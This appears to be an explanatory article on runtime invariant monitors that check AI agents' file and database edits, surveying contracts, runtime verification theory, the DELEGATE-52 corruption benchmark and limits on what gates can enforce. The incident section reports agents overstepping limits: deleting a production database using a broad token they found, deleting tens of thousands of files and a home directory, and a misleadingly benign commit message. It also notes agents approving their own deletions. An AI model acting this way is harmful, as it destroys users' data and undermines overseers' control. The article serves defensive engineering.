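# Runtime Invariant Monitors as a Safeguard Against Destructive Edits by AI Agents

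## Monitors, invariants and destructive edits

A runtime invariant monitor is a program that watches an AI agent work and checks each edit against conditions a developer wrote beforehand. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by writing files, running commands or changing database records. Most edits do what the user asked, but some also remove or corrupt content the user did not ask to change. Such edits are destructive even if the result looks well formed. Typical conditions for a document are that its headings are still there, its text has not shrunk by half, and every citation still leads to an entry in the reference list. When an edit breaks a condition, the monitor blocks the edit or restores the earlier version.

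Software engineers developed invariants and runtime monitoring for ordinary programs, whose source code an engineer can study before anyone runs it. An agent's next edit comes from a language model, and nobody can predict it from the model's weights, so a check at the moment of editing has to catch more errors.

### How an agent edits

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold, finds requests for actions in that text, carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then produces its next request. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that every agent in which the model chooses the next step has tools for reading, searching, editing and executing. The editing tools differ in ways that affect how damage occurs.

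The crudest way for a model to edit a file is to rewrite all of it. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, call this the predominant way for models to edit code and warn that it raises the risk of unintended changes. They describe any edit format as a pair of functions with Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′, where C is the old text and C′ is the new text. Diff gives what the model has to write, and Patch is the program that applies it. When the model rewrites the whole file, Diff(C, C′) is C′, and Patch does not use C. Text from the old file survives only if the model writes it out again, so a request to change one date puts every other line at risk.

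Models still rewrite code in full partly because they are good at it. Cheng and colleagues trained a small open model on several formats and tested it on five sets of code-editing tasks. It solved 57% of them on average when it rewrote the code in full, and at best 38% when it had to locate its changes by line number. Formats that locate a change by the surrounding text reached 54%, and a version that replaces one whole function at a time matched full rewriting.

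Many agents replace a span instead. The model supplies the old string and the new one, and the scaffold swaps them. Five of Rombaut's 13 agents work this way, although their developers built them independently. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documentation, which covers the tool that lets the company's Claude models edit files, requires the old string to match exactly one place in the file, including spaces. If it matches nowhere or in more than one place, the tool returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. The call can't change text outside the matched span, but the model can still choose the wrong span or write the wrong replacement. With OpenAI's apply_patch tool, the model returns a list of operations that each create, update or delete a single file, and the developer's own program applies them.

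An agent can also change files by running shell commands instead of using editing tools. Mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal agent in Rombaut's sample, has a command shell as its only tool. A single shell command can alter every file in a folder. The scaffold receives only the text of the command, so a monitor has to compare the files before and after to find out what changed. Databases raise the same difficulty. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* lists a tool that lets an agent execute any valid SQL statement, including statements that change rows, redefine tables or grant access. A delete statement without a "where" clause is valid SQL, and it empties the table.

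### Invariants, contracts and frame conditions

The conditions that monitors check come from attempts to prove programs correct. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare built on earlier work by Robert Floyd and introduced the notation P{Q}R. The notation means that if P is true before the program Q starts, and Q finishes, then R is true at the end. P is the precondition, and programmers now call R the postcondition.

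Hoare also gave a rule for loops. If a condition P is true at the start and each step of the loop leaves it true, then P is still true after any number of steps. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, keeping a remainder r and a quotient q, and x = r + y × q stays true at every step. To divide 17 by 5, the program starts with r = 17 and q = 0, moves to 12 and 1, then to 7 and 2, and stops at 2 and 3. A condition like this equation is called an invariant. A document's invariants must hold before and after every edit, and the same reasoning applies. If a report has all its headings today and no edit removes one, it will still have them all after a hundred edits, so the monitor only has to check one edit at a time.

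But the equation also holds at the start, when r is 17, q is 0 and the program has not divided anything. Hoare therefore adds that the final remainder must be smaller than y, and he describes even the two conditions together as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Similarly, a document with all its headings in place may still be incorrect.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, moved conditions of this kind from proofs into the program text, where the computer can check them as the program runs. A contract pairs a precondition, which must hold before an action, with a postcondition, which its result must meet. Meyer compares one piece of software calling another to a client hiring a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier owes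 nothing. A broken precondition points to a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition to a bug in the routine. In Eiffel, Meyer's programming language, developers can switch the checks on in stages, and a violation then raises an exception.

Meyer requires an invariant to hold after each routine that outside callers can use, but not while the routine is running. This exception matters for editing because an agent may move a section by cutting it and then pasting it elsewhere, and the document lacks a heading between the two steps. A monitor that treats the cut as a complete edit will stop a harmless move.

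An agent is both a client and a supplier under such contracts. As the client of its editing tool, it must meet the precondition that the old string match exactly once. A tool that overwrites a long file with a shorter one on request has fulfilled its contract. But the agent is also the user's supplier, and if the shorter file lacks a section that nobody wanted to lose, the agent has broken a possibly unwritten contract with the user.

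Even a written contract tends to leave something out. Meyer gives the example of a routine that adds a child to a node in a tree. Its two postconditions are that the new child has this node as its parent and that the number of children has gone up by one. A routine that added two children and removed an old one would satisfy both. To exclude it, the contract needs a frame condition, which states what an action must leave unchanged, in this case all the existing children. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) address this gap in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*. When someone asks an agent to correct a date, the postcondition is that the date is right, and the frame condition is that the rest of the document is unchanged. People rarely state the frame condition, because a human editor would take it for granted.

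### Traces and monitors

Hoare wanted to establish his conditions for every possible run before the program goes into use. Runtime verification checks only the run that is taking place. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2009) defines a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". The trace is the recorded sequence of what the system did, and for an agent it consists of the actions and their results. The results need to come from the files themselves. One version of Agentless, another of the agents in Rombaut's study, answers every edit request from the model with the same success message and applies the edits afterwards, so the message contains no information about the file.

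An online monitor reads the trace as it grows, while an offline monitor reads a finished recording. A monitor can report that the property holds, that the run has violated it, or that it is too early to tell. The simplest properties to monitor are safety properties, whose violations each occur at a definite point in the trace. "No edit removes a heading" is a safety property because any run that violates it contains a first edit that removes a heading.

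In Leucker and Schallhart's strict sense, runtime verification only detects violations, and stopping or repairing them is a further step. In their example, a web server's monitor detects a request for a document from someone who has not logged in, and extra code shows the login page instead. Protecting a document also requires a step beyond detection. A blocking monitor checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it. Papers on AI agents also call such a program a guardrail, a gate or a shield, often interchangeably.

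A monitor can check an edit before it takes effect by staging it, which means applying the edit to a copy and replacing the original only if the copy passes the checks. The agent Moatless Tools has a mode that makes staging easy because it keeps all changes in memory and writes nothing to disk. Alternatively, a monitor can let the edit happen and undo it if it violates an invariant. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a programmer's editor, stores a snapshot of the files in a separate repository after every tool call, so it can roll back without disturbing the user's own version history. Anthropic also advises developers to back up a file before each edit and verify the changes afterwards. It gives the example of a syntax check for Python files, which a file that has lost an entire function will usually pass.

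Both arrangements need a baseline, the version of the document that the monitor compares the edit against. The obvious choice is the version immediately before the edit. The monitor could also use the version from the start of the session, which can produce a different result after fifty small cuts.

### Tests, proofs, permissions and second opinions

Monitoring resembles testing, and Leucker and Schallhart describe a monitor built into finished software as "testing forever". However, a tester chooses inputs in advance and compares the outputs with the expected ones, while a monitor checks whatever the real run produces. If an agent handles 490 of 500 trial edits well, its developer has evidence of how reliable the agent is, but the user still cannot tell whether the agent handled a particular later edit well.

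Model checking, an automatic method of proof, can offer stronger guarantees than monitoring because it examines every possible execution of a model of the system before the run. A monitor has to decide only whether one observed execution is acceptable, which often takes far less computation. It also works on a system whose inner workings are unknown, as a language model's largely are. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. It found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, though its guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches of a run.

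Access permissions limit which files and commands an agent can use. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a read-only counterpart to the SQL tool, and an agent that has only this tool cannot delete a row through it. For an agent that only needs to read, this is better protection than any monitor. But an agent that has to correct a date in a report needs permission to write to the report, and the same permission lets it overwrite section 7. The monitors discussed here check what an edit does to the content once the agent has legitimate access.

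Finally, a developer can use a second model to judge the agent's actions. In Rombaut's sample, only Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, does this. A separate model scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and the scaffold blocks calls that score above 80. A model can compare the meaning of two sentences, which a program that counts headings cannot do. But its judgement may be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee, and a cleverly worded document might sway it. An invariant check applies a fixed rule, so it returns the same result for the same edit every time. A developer can also combine the two. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that requiring an edit to pass both a fixed check and a model never lets through more bad work than the fixed check alone.

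### False alarms and misses

A monitor raises a false alarm when it flags a legitimate edit, and it misses when it lets a destructive edit through. Bhardwaj and colleagues call these errors false rejects and false accepts. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate edits that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of destructive edits that it lets through. A low rate of one means little without the other, since a monitor could avoid all misses by blocking every edit, or all false alarms by blocking none.

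Counting either requires deciding which edits are destructive. That depends on the request as well as the change to the file, so a monitor that compares only the old and new versions of the file lacks part of the evidence.

### Five test edits

Five invented edits illustrate these distinctions. Each starts from the same baseline report of 4,000 words, with 12 headings, 30 citations and 50 figures (numbers stated in the text).

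| Edit | Request | What the agent does | Destructive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct a date | Changes that line only | No |
| B | Correct a date | Regenerates the whole file and drops section 7, with 400 words and 3 citations | Yes |
| C | Correct a date | Corrects it, and also turns a 200 elsewhere into 800 | Yes |
| D | Merge sections 4 and 5 and cut repetition | Does so well, removing 900 words and one heading | No |
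| E | Tighten section 6 | Keeps the length, headings, citations and figures, but turns "did not reduce" into "reduced" | Yes |

Edit B is an accident that can easily happen when an agent rewrites a whole file. Suppose the new file has the right date but is missing section 7, and the text still reads smoothly from section 6 to section 8. A user who opens the file to check the date will think the edit succeeded. Edit C corrupts a single digit, and the sentence around it is still grammatical and may well be plausible.

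Edit D removes more than twice as many words as B, and like B it leaves the report one heading short. It is legitimate because the user asked for a merger and for cuts, and because the 900 words it removed were repetition. If the agent had instead removed a finding that appeared nowhere else, the edit would have been destructive even with the same word and heading counts.

Edit E is the hardest to classify by where the agent worked, because the user asked for changes to section 6 and the agent made them there. But tightening a passage means improving its prose without changing its content, and the report now claims an effect that its evidence did not show. E breaks the frame condition that the section's claims stay the same, which the user did not state explicitly.

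## How agents damage the documents and files they edit

Edit B in the table above lost a whole section, which is deletion. Edits C and E kept every section, citation and figure but made some of the content wrong, which is corruption. A deletion changes things a program can count, but a corruption may not, so a developer choosing invariants needs to know which kind of damage agents cause more often. The developer also needs to know whether the damage builds up in small steps or happens all at once.

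*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft Research, April 2026) presents DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that tests how well language models preserve a document over a long series of edits.

### A test built from reversible edits

Scoring an edit normally requires a correct version for comparison, and writing thousands of these by hand is expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided the need for them by pairing every edit with its inverse. In one task, the model splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by expense category. In a new session, the model merges those files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so any difference in content counts as damage.

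The model turns the original s into t = LLM(s; x→), where x→ is the forward instruction. In a second session, it turns t into ŝ = LLM(t; x←), where x← is the inverse. The second session has no record of the first, so the model has to work out the inverse edit from the files in front of it. Laban told VentureBeat, in *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, that this is not simply a test of whether a model can press "undo". A similarity function sim(s, ŝ) gives a score between 0 and 1, reported as a percentage. The next round trip starts from ŝ, so errors carry over. The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 edits.

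The benchmark has 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including Python code, crystallography, genealogy, music notation and recipes. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and usually five to ten pairs of edits. Each also contains 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are files on a related topic that none of the edits need.

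Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each domain. The recipe scorer parses the text into lists of ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g, the same slip as in edit C, lowers it considerably. The researchers also tested each scorer by removing K of a document's N blocks and checking that the score was no higher than 1 − K/N.

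A model that returned every document unchanged would get a perfect score, so the researchers had GPT 5.4 judge whether each of 12,409 edits was an attempt to follow the instruction. It judged 93.8% to be full or partial attempts. Partial attempts made up 16.7% of all the edits, and because they are probably easier to reverse, the scores may be somewhat too high.

### How much content the models lost

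All 19 models lost content, and by the end they had lost half of it on average. The table shows the scores of the three best models and three others.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

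A short trial can be misleading. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. In a series extended to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7 and was still falling, though more slowly.

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Python was the only domain where most models met that standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. The researchers connect Python's result with earlier findings that models do best in fields where a program can check their answers during training. In a separate analysis of GPT 5.2, scores were higher for repetitive documents and lower for natural prose, though each effect was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. A monitor for reports or financial records therefore has more damage to catch than one for Python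 files, which models already edit fairly well.

Varied edits did more damage than repeated ones. GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating a single pair of edits ten times, but 66.9 after cycling through different edits on the same documents. Each new type of edit introduced new errors, while repetition led to a fairly stable cycle.

Damage also increased with document length. The researchers took five documents of about 10,000 tokens and cut each down to smaller sizes, keeping the edits the same and leaving out the distractors. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on the 1,000-token versions and 59.9 on the full ones. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after 20.

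Distractors lowered scores slightly at first and more later. Without them, GPT 5.4 scored 0.4 points higher after two edits and 6.3 points higher after 20. Three other GPT models finished 3 to 8 points higher without distractors.

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out the modified files in full, which the comparison of edit formats above suggested is the riskiest way to edit. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. All four did worse with the tools, by 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools made the models process two to five times as much input, and long inputs tend to make models less accurate.

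However, this experiment provides little evidence about agents that edit by replacing a span of text. The writing tool created or overwrote a whole file, and the agents had no tool for replacing one string with another. They could make a local change only by writing a program to do it, which GPT 5.4 did in about half of its tasks and GPT 4.1 in at most about a quarter.

### Most of the loss comes from a few large failures

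Although the average scores fall smoothly, most of the loss in individual runs comes from large drops in single round trips. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip in which the score drops by at least 10 points. These failures account for between 80.9% and 97.0% of the total loss, depending on the model. In the other round trips, the document often comes back almost intact.

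Better models have fewer critical failures and have them later. The share of runs with at least one critical failure rose from 6.5% after the first round trip to 38.1% after the tenth for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 13.7% to 49.7% for Claude 4.6 Opus, and from 13.9% to 55.2% for GPT 5.4.

This pattern favours checking each edit as it happens. Most of the damage comes from large losses in a few steps, so a check on a single edit has a large change to detect. Comparing against an older baseline is still useful for the remainder, which is 19% of the loss for GPT 5.4, because small, steady losses would show up only that way.

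Monitoring is harder than it appears from these figures, for two reasons. The 10 points are measured on a semantic score, so a recipe can lose 10 points without losing a tenth of its words. The benchmark also scores a whole round trip, which doesn't show whether the forward edit or the inverse caused the damage. A monitor has to judge the forward edit alone, and when that edit splits the ledger into a dozen category files, the monitor cannot simply compare them with the original and expect a match.

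### Weaker models delete and stronger models corrupt

To separate deletion from corruption, Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as the entries in a ledger, before and after. Let n_ref be the number in the original, n_gen the number in the reconstruction and s the score. Then

- coverage = min(n_gen / n_ref, 1)
- deletion = 1 − coverage
- corruption = coverage − s

and the last two add up to the total loss, 1 − s. Suppose a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 entries and a score of 0.80. Coverage is 0.95, so deletion accounts for 5 points of the loss and corruption for the other 15.

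They applied this to the 38 domains in which such a count is meaningful. For the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, deletion made up 70–73% of the loss. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, it made up only 22–27%, and the rest came from content that was still there but wrong.

The coverage formula is close to what a simple monitor would compute, since "the document still has as many entries as before" is a natural invariant. On these figures, a monitor that only counted entries could have detected most of what GPT 4o lost, but it would have missed roughly three quarters of what the two Claude models lost. So as models improve, they do less damage, but a count detects a smaller share of it.

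The count also understates deletion in some cases. If a model drops five real entries and invents five others, coverage stays at 1 and the formula assigns the whole loss to corruption. A second analysis avoids this problem by sorting tagged failures into 11 types and counting content loss and truncation as deletion. By that method, deletion made up 35% of failures overall, ranging from 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 43% for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Chat. The gap between weak and strong models runs in the same direction as in the first analysis but is much narrower. This may be partly because the second method gives small and large failures the same weight.

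Laban and colleagues report critical failures and the deletion–corruption split separately, so it is unclear how many critical failures left the element count unchanged. A monitor that only counts elements would miss those failures.

### General similarity measures miss much of the damage

Writing 52 scoring programs is a lot of work, so a developer might prefer one general measure of text similarity. Laban and colleagues tested several on 9,851 reconstructed documents. Some compared characters or word sequences, and others compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The researchers also asked GPT 5.4 and GPT 5 Nano to rate how equivalent the two versions of each document were, from 0 to 100.

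The researchers then calculated how well each measure's ranking of the documents agreed with the ranking by the domain-specific scores. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. GPT 5.4 did best, with 0.634 on the full sample. But that sample includes empty and badly truncated documents, which any measure can detect. Among the roughly 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original, GPT 5.4's correlation fell to 0.474. Squaring the correlation shows that the best general measure explained about 22% of the variance in the domain-specific score for these documents, compared with about 40% on the full sample. Simple comparisons of characters or word sequences reached a correlation of about 0.40 on the same documents, close to GPT 5.4's result.

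Character and word comparisons marked documents down for harmless changes in wording or layout, which would cause false alarms in a monitor. Embeddings and model judges gave high marks to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors, so a monitor that relied on them would miss some of the damage.

However, a correlation doesn't measure how often a monitor would miss damage. A monitor only has to decide whether to accept an edit, and a measure that ranks damaged documents poorly might still separate the worst from the rest. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the domain-specific scores are also imperfect, and some of the disagreement may come from errors in their own programs. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on a single similarity threshold when the edited document is about as long as the original.

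A developer also could not simply install the 52 scoring programs as monitors. The programs work because the correct result of every round trip is the original document, but when a user asks an agent to merge two sections, no correct result exists in advance. The part of each program that reads a document into its elements is more reusable. A monitor could use it to check that an agent asked to correct one ledger entry had left the others unchanged.

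### Limits of the benchmark

DELEGATE-52 covers only edits that have an exact inverse, so it leaves out common requests like "tighten section 6", which have many acceptable results. It is also weighted toward structured formats, because a program has to be able to read the files. During the test, nobody reviews the work between edits, and the model gets no user feedback that would let it correct itself.

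Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 edits, and at less than 1% on average in Python. It adds that the benchmark does not measure task completion or user satisfaction, and that its simple set of tools does not represent production systems, which can reduce the damage through verification loops and specialised tools. A runtime monitor is one form of verification, so the scores roughly indicate how much damage it would face if there were no other safeguards.

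The scores also cover only models released by early 2026. GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5, while GPT 4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7. Newer models have come out since, and if improvement has continued at that rate, they probably damage documents less. The split between deletion and corruption may also have changed again.

### Incidents of outright deletion

In DELEGATE-52, an agent could damage only the few files in its work environment. Agents with access to real disks and servers have deleted far more in a single action. Most reports of these deletions come from users, who can be wrong about the cause. One developer on Hacker News blamed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for repeatedly wiping uncommitted work, but later found that a tool of their own was resetting the folder. Such reports are also weak evidence of how common deletion is compared with corruption, because people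 soon notice a lost database, while a wrong digit in a ledger can go unnoticed for years.

The best-documented case is the loss of PocketOS's live database, which both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, have described. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups with one API call to Railway. The AI Incident Database dates the loss to 24 April 2026 and records that the agent was working on a test version of the system at the time.

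Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the deletion and explains how it was possible. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment. Users who deleted a volume (a unit of storage) through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Nobody had asked the agent to delete a database, and Abdelwahab says it did so while trying to fix something unrelated.

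Crane wrote that the agent had deleted the backups, while Abdelwahab says the call only made them look unavailable. Railway recovered all the data and has extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to those made through its API.

The damage was only deletion, but the agent never edited a document, so no invariant on a document's text would have applied. The call was valid and carried a valid token. A monitor could have stopped the call only by examining it before the agent sent it. A token limited to the test environment should have prevented the deletion without a monitor.

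In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on Windows in 103 seconds. The story is based on the developer's own account in a Reddit post, which had disappeared by the time TechRadar published *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest retelling in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

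According to the developer, the agent was asked to refresh a mirror, or second copy, of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, but left the junctions themselves in place. Of the 55,550 deleted files recorded in its log, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer identified the rest as the live project.

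The deletion also reached the folder where Git, the version-control system, keeps the project's history. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. The agent reported the mistake only after the script had finished.

Here too, the agent deleted files without using an editing tool. It had a reason to delete the old mirror, and a monitor that checked only the folder name in the command would not have flagged the error. To catch it, the monitor would have had to follow the junctions to their real destinations before the script ran, or stop the script once it had deleted more files than the mirror contained. Comparing the project before and after would have detected the loss at once, but the monitor could have restored the files only from a copy that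 the script could not reach.

Newer models still cause such accidents. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

In *Claude Code ate my repo*, another user, spikelab, describes a Git commit that recorded the deletion of 875 of a project's 876 files. Git builds each commit, or new version of the project, from a list of files called the index. For some reason the index held only one file when an automatic script ran at the end of the agent's turn. The script checked only whether there were changes to commit, so it committed the 875 deletions along with a modification to the remaining file.

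A language model then wrote the commit message, "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files". This was a reasonable summary of the change, but it made the accident look like routine tidying, because the model was given only the change and no information about whether anyone had asked for it. The previous version still listed all 876 files, so this deletion was easier to reverse than the other two, provided someone noticed it. A count of the files before and after would have exposed it immediately.

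## What a monitor can and cannot enforce

A monitor has to decide whether to allow each action when the agent proposes it, without knowing what the agent will do next, so it cannot enforce some rules however carefully a developer writes the check. It cannot enforce others because no program can work out whether an edit satisfies them. A monitor that can delay an edit, or try it out on a copy, can enforce more rules than one that must allow or refuse it at once, but it still cannot enforce a rule that no program can check.

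### Monitors that can only stop the agent

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. Each violation of a safety property occurs at a definite point in the program's execution. The paper counts firewalls and most operating-system protections among these monitors.

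A monitor observes a single run, so it can enforce only rules that a run keeps or breaks regardless of what happens in other runs. It has no access to future steps, and the run may end at any moment, so it cannot allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will repair it. A run that has broken the rule must therefore count as broken however it continues. The monitor must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

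The rule "Never delete a file without prior approval" meets these conditions. The monitor keeps a list of approved files and adds to it whenever the user approves a deletion. When the agent tries to delete a file that is not on the list, the monitor stops it. The run "approve A, delete A, delete B" violates the rule at its third step, and no later action can undo the violation.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "every deletion is eventually followed by a backup" by terminating the agent. If the agent deletes a file and then makes ten edits without a backup, the eleventh step could still be the backup, and so could the hundredth. There is therefore no step at which the agent has definitely broken the rule, and terminating it early would prevent the backup.

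A developer can often find a safety property close to the intended rule, such as "every deletion is preceded by a backup," which also protects the file better. A deadline such as "a backup follows within ten steps" is also a safety property, but it works less well. A monitor that can only terminate the agent would enforce it by stopping the run before the tenth step, leaving the file deleted with no backup. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver. If the deadline is in seconds, the monitor cannot enforce it at all, because time keeps passing after the agent is stopped.

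A monitor cannot enforce some rules because they require comparing different runs. For example, whether information flows from one file into another depends on what the second file would have contained if the first had been different. A developer might want an agent's edits not to depend on the irrelevant files in its folder, but the trace of a single run cannot show whether they do.

Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor observes every relevant action and that the program it watches cannot alter the monitor. In one of Schneider's examples, a rule forbids sending messages after reading a file, so the developer has to identify every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system. A monitor that guards against deletion must likewise catch an agent that calls a delete tool, overwrites a file with nothing, or runs a script that follows links into another folder, as in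 the Windows incident above. The second assumption fails if the list of approved files is in a folder that the agent can edit, because the agent can then approve its own deletions.

### Monitors that hold actions back

*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can do more than terminate a program. An edit automaton can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions of its own. By combining the two, it can hold an action back and release it later.

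This is enough to enforce the backup rule. When the agent tries to delete a file, the automaton withholds the deletion. If the agent then makes a backup, the automaton releases both actions. Otherwise, the file is never deleted. For runs of finite length, the same method works for any rule that a program can check on the run so far. The automaton withholds all actions until the run satisfies the rule, then releases them.

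Edit automata have this extra power only when the monitor may delay the actions of a legitimate run. Ligatti and colleagues also considered a stricter standard, under which the monitor must pass on every action of a legitimate run as soon as the program attempts it. If the program could attempt any sequence of actions, edit automata that meet this standard enforce only safety properties, just like monitors that can only terminate the program.

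Delaying an AI agent's action can cause problems because the agent chooses its next step based on the result of the last one. If a monitor delays a file deletion, an agent that then lists the folder will find the file still there and may try to delete it another way.

### Gates that must decide at once

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents whose actions cannot be undone. Its monitor is a gate that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action based on the history of actions that have already taken effect.

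Ray defines two requirements for a gate:

- It is *sound* if, whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never violate the policy.
- It is *transparent* if, whenever the agent's proposals comply with the policy, the actions that take effect match the proposals at every step.

As with misses and false alarms, a gate can easily achieve either one at the expense of the other.

Let Good(P) be the set of finite traces that have not yet violated the policy P. Provided that at least one trace satisfies P, a gate can enforce P soundly and transparently if and only if P is a safety property and an automaton of the kind the gate runs on can recognise Good(P) (Theorem 1). Ray's automata have a finite set of states, counters, and some memory for data such as names. They can also read a fixed list of yes-or-no facts supplied from outside.

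Ray proves the "if" part by building the gate, which runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would take the trace out of Good(P). The gate is sound because a run can violate a safety property only through such an action, and transparent because a compliant run never contains one.

The "only if" part is proved by contradiction. If P is not a safety property, then some infinite trace violates it even though every finite beginning of that trace could still be extended to a compliant one. For the backup rule, "delete, edit, edit, edit…" is such a trace. At each step, the gate has the same history as in a run where the backup comes next. A transparent gate must allow that run, so it must also allow the step here. It therefore allows the whole violating trace and is not sound. Ray's formal definition of soundness covers only traces with a definite point of violation, which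 this trace lacks, so the argument works only if soundness means that the complete trace satisfies the policy. The remaining claim, that an automaton can recognise Good(P), follows because the gate itself can serve as the recogniser, rejecting a trace when it first refuses a step.

Proposition 1 uses the policy that every "pay" is eventually followed by a "confirm" to show that gates are strictly weaker than edit automata. A gate that blocks the first payment is not transparent, because it interferes with the legitimate run "pay, confirm". A gate that allows the payment cannot reverse it if no confirmation comes. An edit automaton can enforce the policy by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray also shows that gates are still limited to safety properties even if they can substitute actions or decide at random.

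Ray attributes the difference to irreversibility, but having to decide immediately matters just as much. A system can postpone even an irreversible payment if the agent can keep working without its result.

### Checking the rules before using them

Theorem 1 provides a working gate for a set of rules in a suitable form, but the rules may still contain mistakes. A rule that can never block anything is probably wrong, so a developer would like to detect such rules in advance. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule set if the rule language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero.

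The proof uses an old result that two such counters and a finite list of instructions can simulate any computer program. Ray converts the instructions into a rule set whose forbidden state is the instruction to halt. The rule set can block something only if the simulated program halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

Rules about edits could easily need counters like these. One might count the sections that the agent has cut but not yet pasted back, and another the citations it has removed but not yet restored. A monitor can still enforce such rules, because it only has to update two numbers after each edit. But an automatic checker may not find every useless rule, so the developer should also test the rules on sample edits. Setting a maximum for every counter makes the question decidable again, because the number of possible states is finite, though it may be very large.

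Ray also describes a restricted language in which an automatic check always works in principle. Its counters only go up, and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. One rule it can express is "The agent may delete at most 500 words per document." Once a counter passes the largest number any rule compares it with, its exact value stops mattering, so the checker has finitely many cases to consider. It also needs to examine only one document, because each document has its own counter and the counters do not interact.

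The restriction can make harmless edits count as violations. A counter that only goes up includes every word the agent has deleted, even words it put back elsewhere. An agent that moves a 600-word section would therefore break the 500-word limit, even though no text is lost.

### Conditions about meaning

Theorem 1 assumes that the gate can look up certain yes-or-no facts, which Ray calls oracle predicates, and that these facts are always correct. Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient needs only arithmetic and a reliable clock, but enforcing a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients involves deciding whether a text contains personal data. In practice a fallible model makes that decision, and Ray analyses its errors statistically.

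Rules about documents divide in the same way. A program can check that no edit removes a heading just by finding the headings. "No edit changes the meaning of text that the request did not cover" is also a safety property, and the monitor can have access to both versions of the document. But it can enforce this rule only as far as a program can determine whether that text means the same thing in both versions.

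No program can determine in general whether two versions of source code always behave the same. For prose, there is no agreed definition of when two versions are equivalent. A developer therefore has to replace the intended relation between versions with one that a program can compute.

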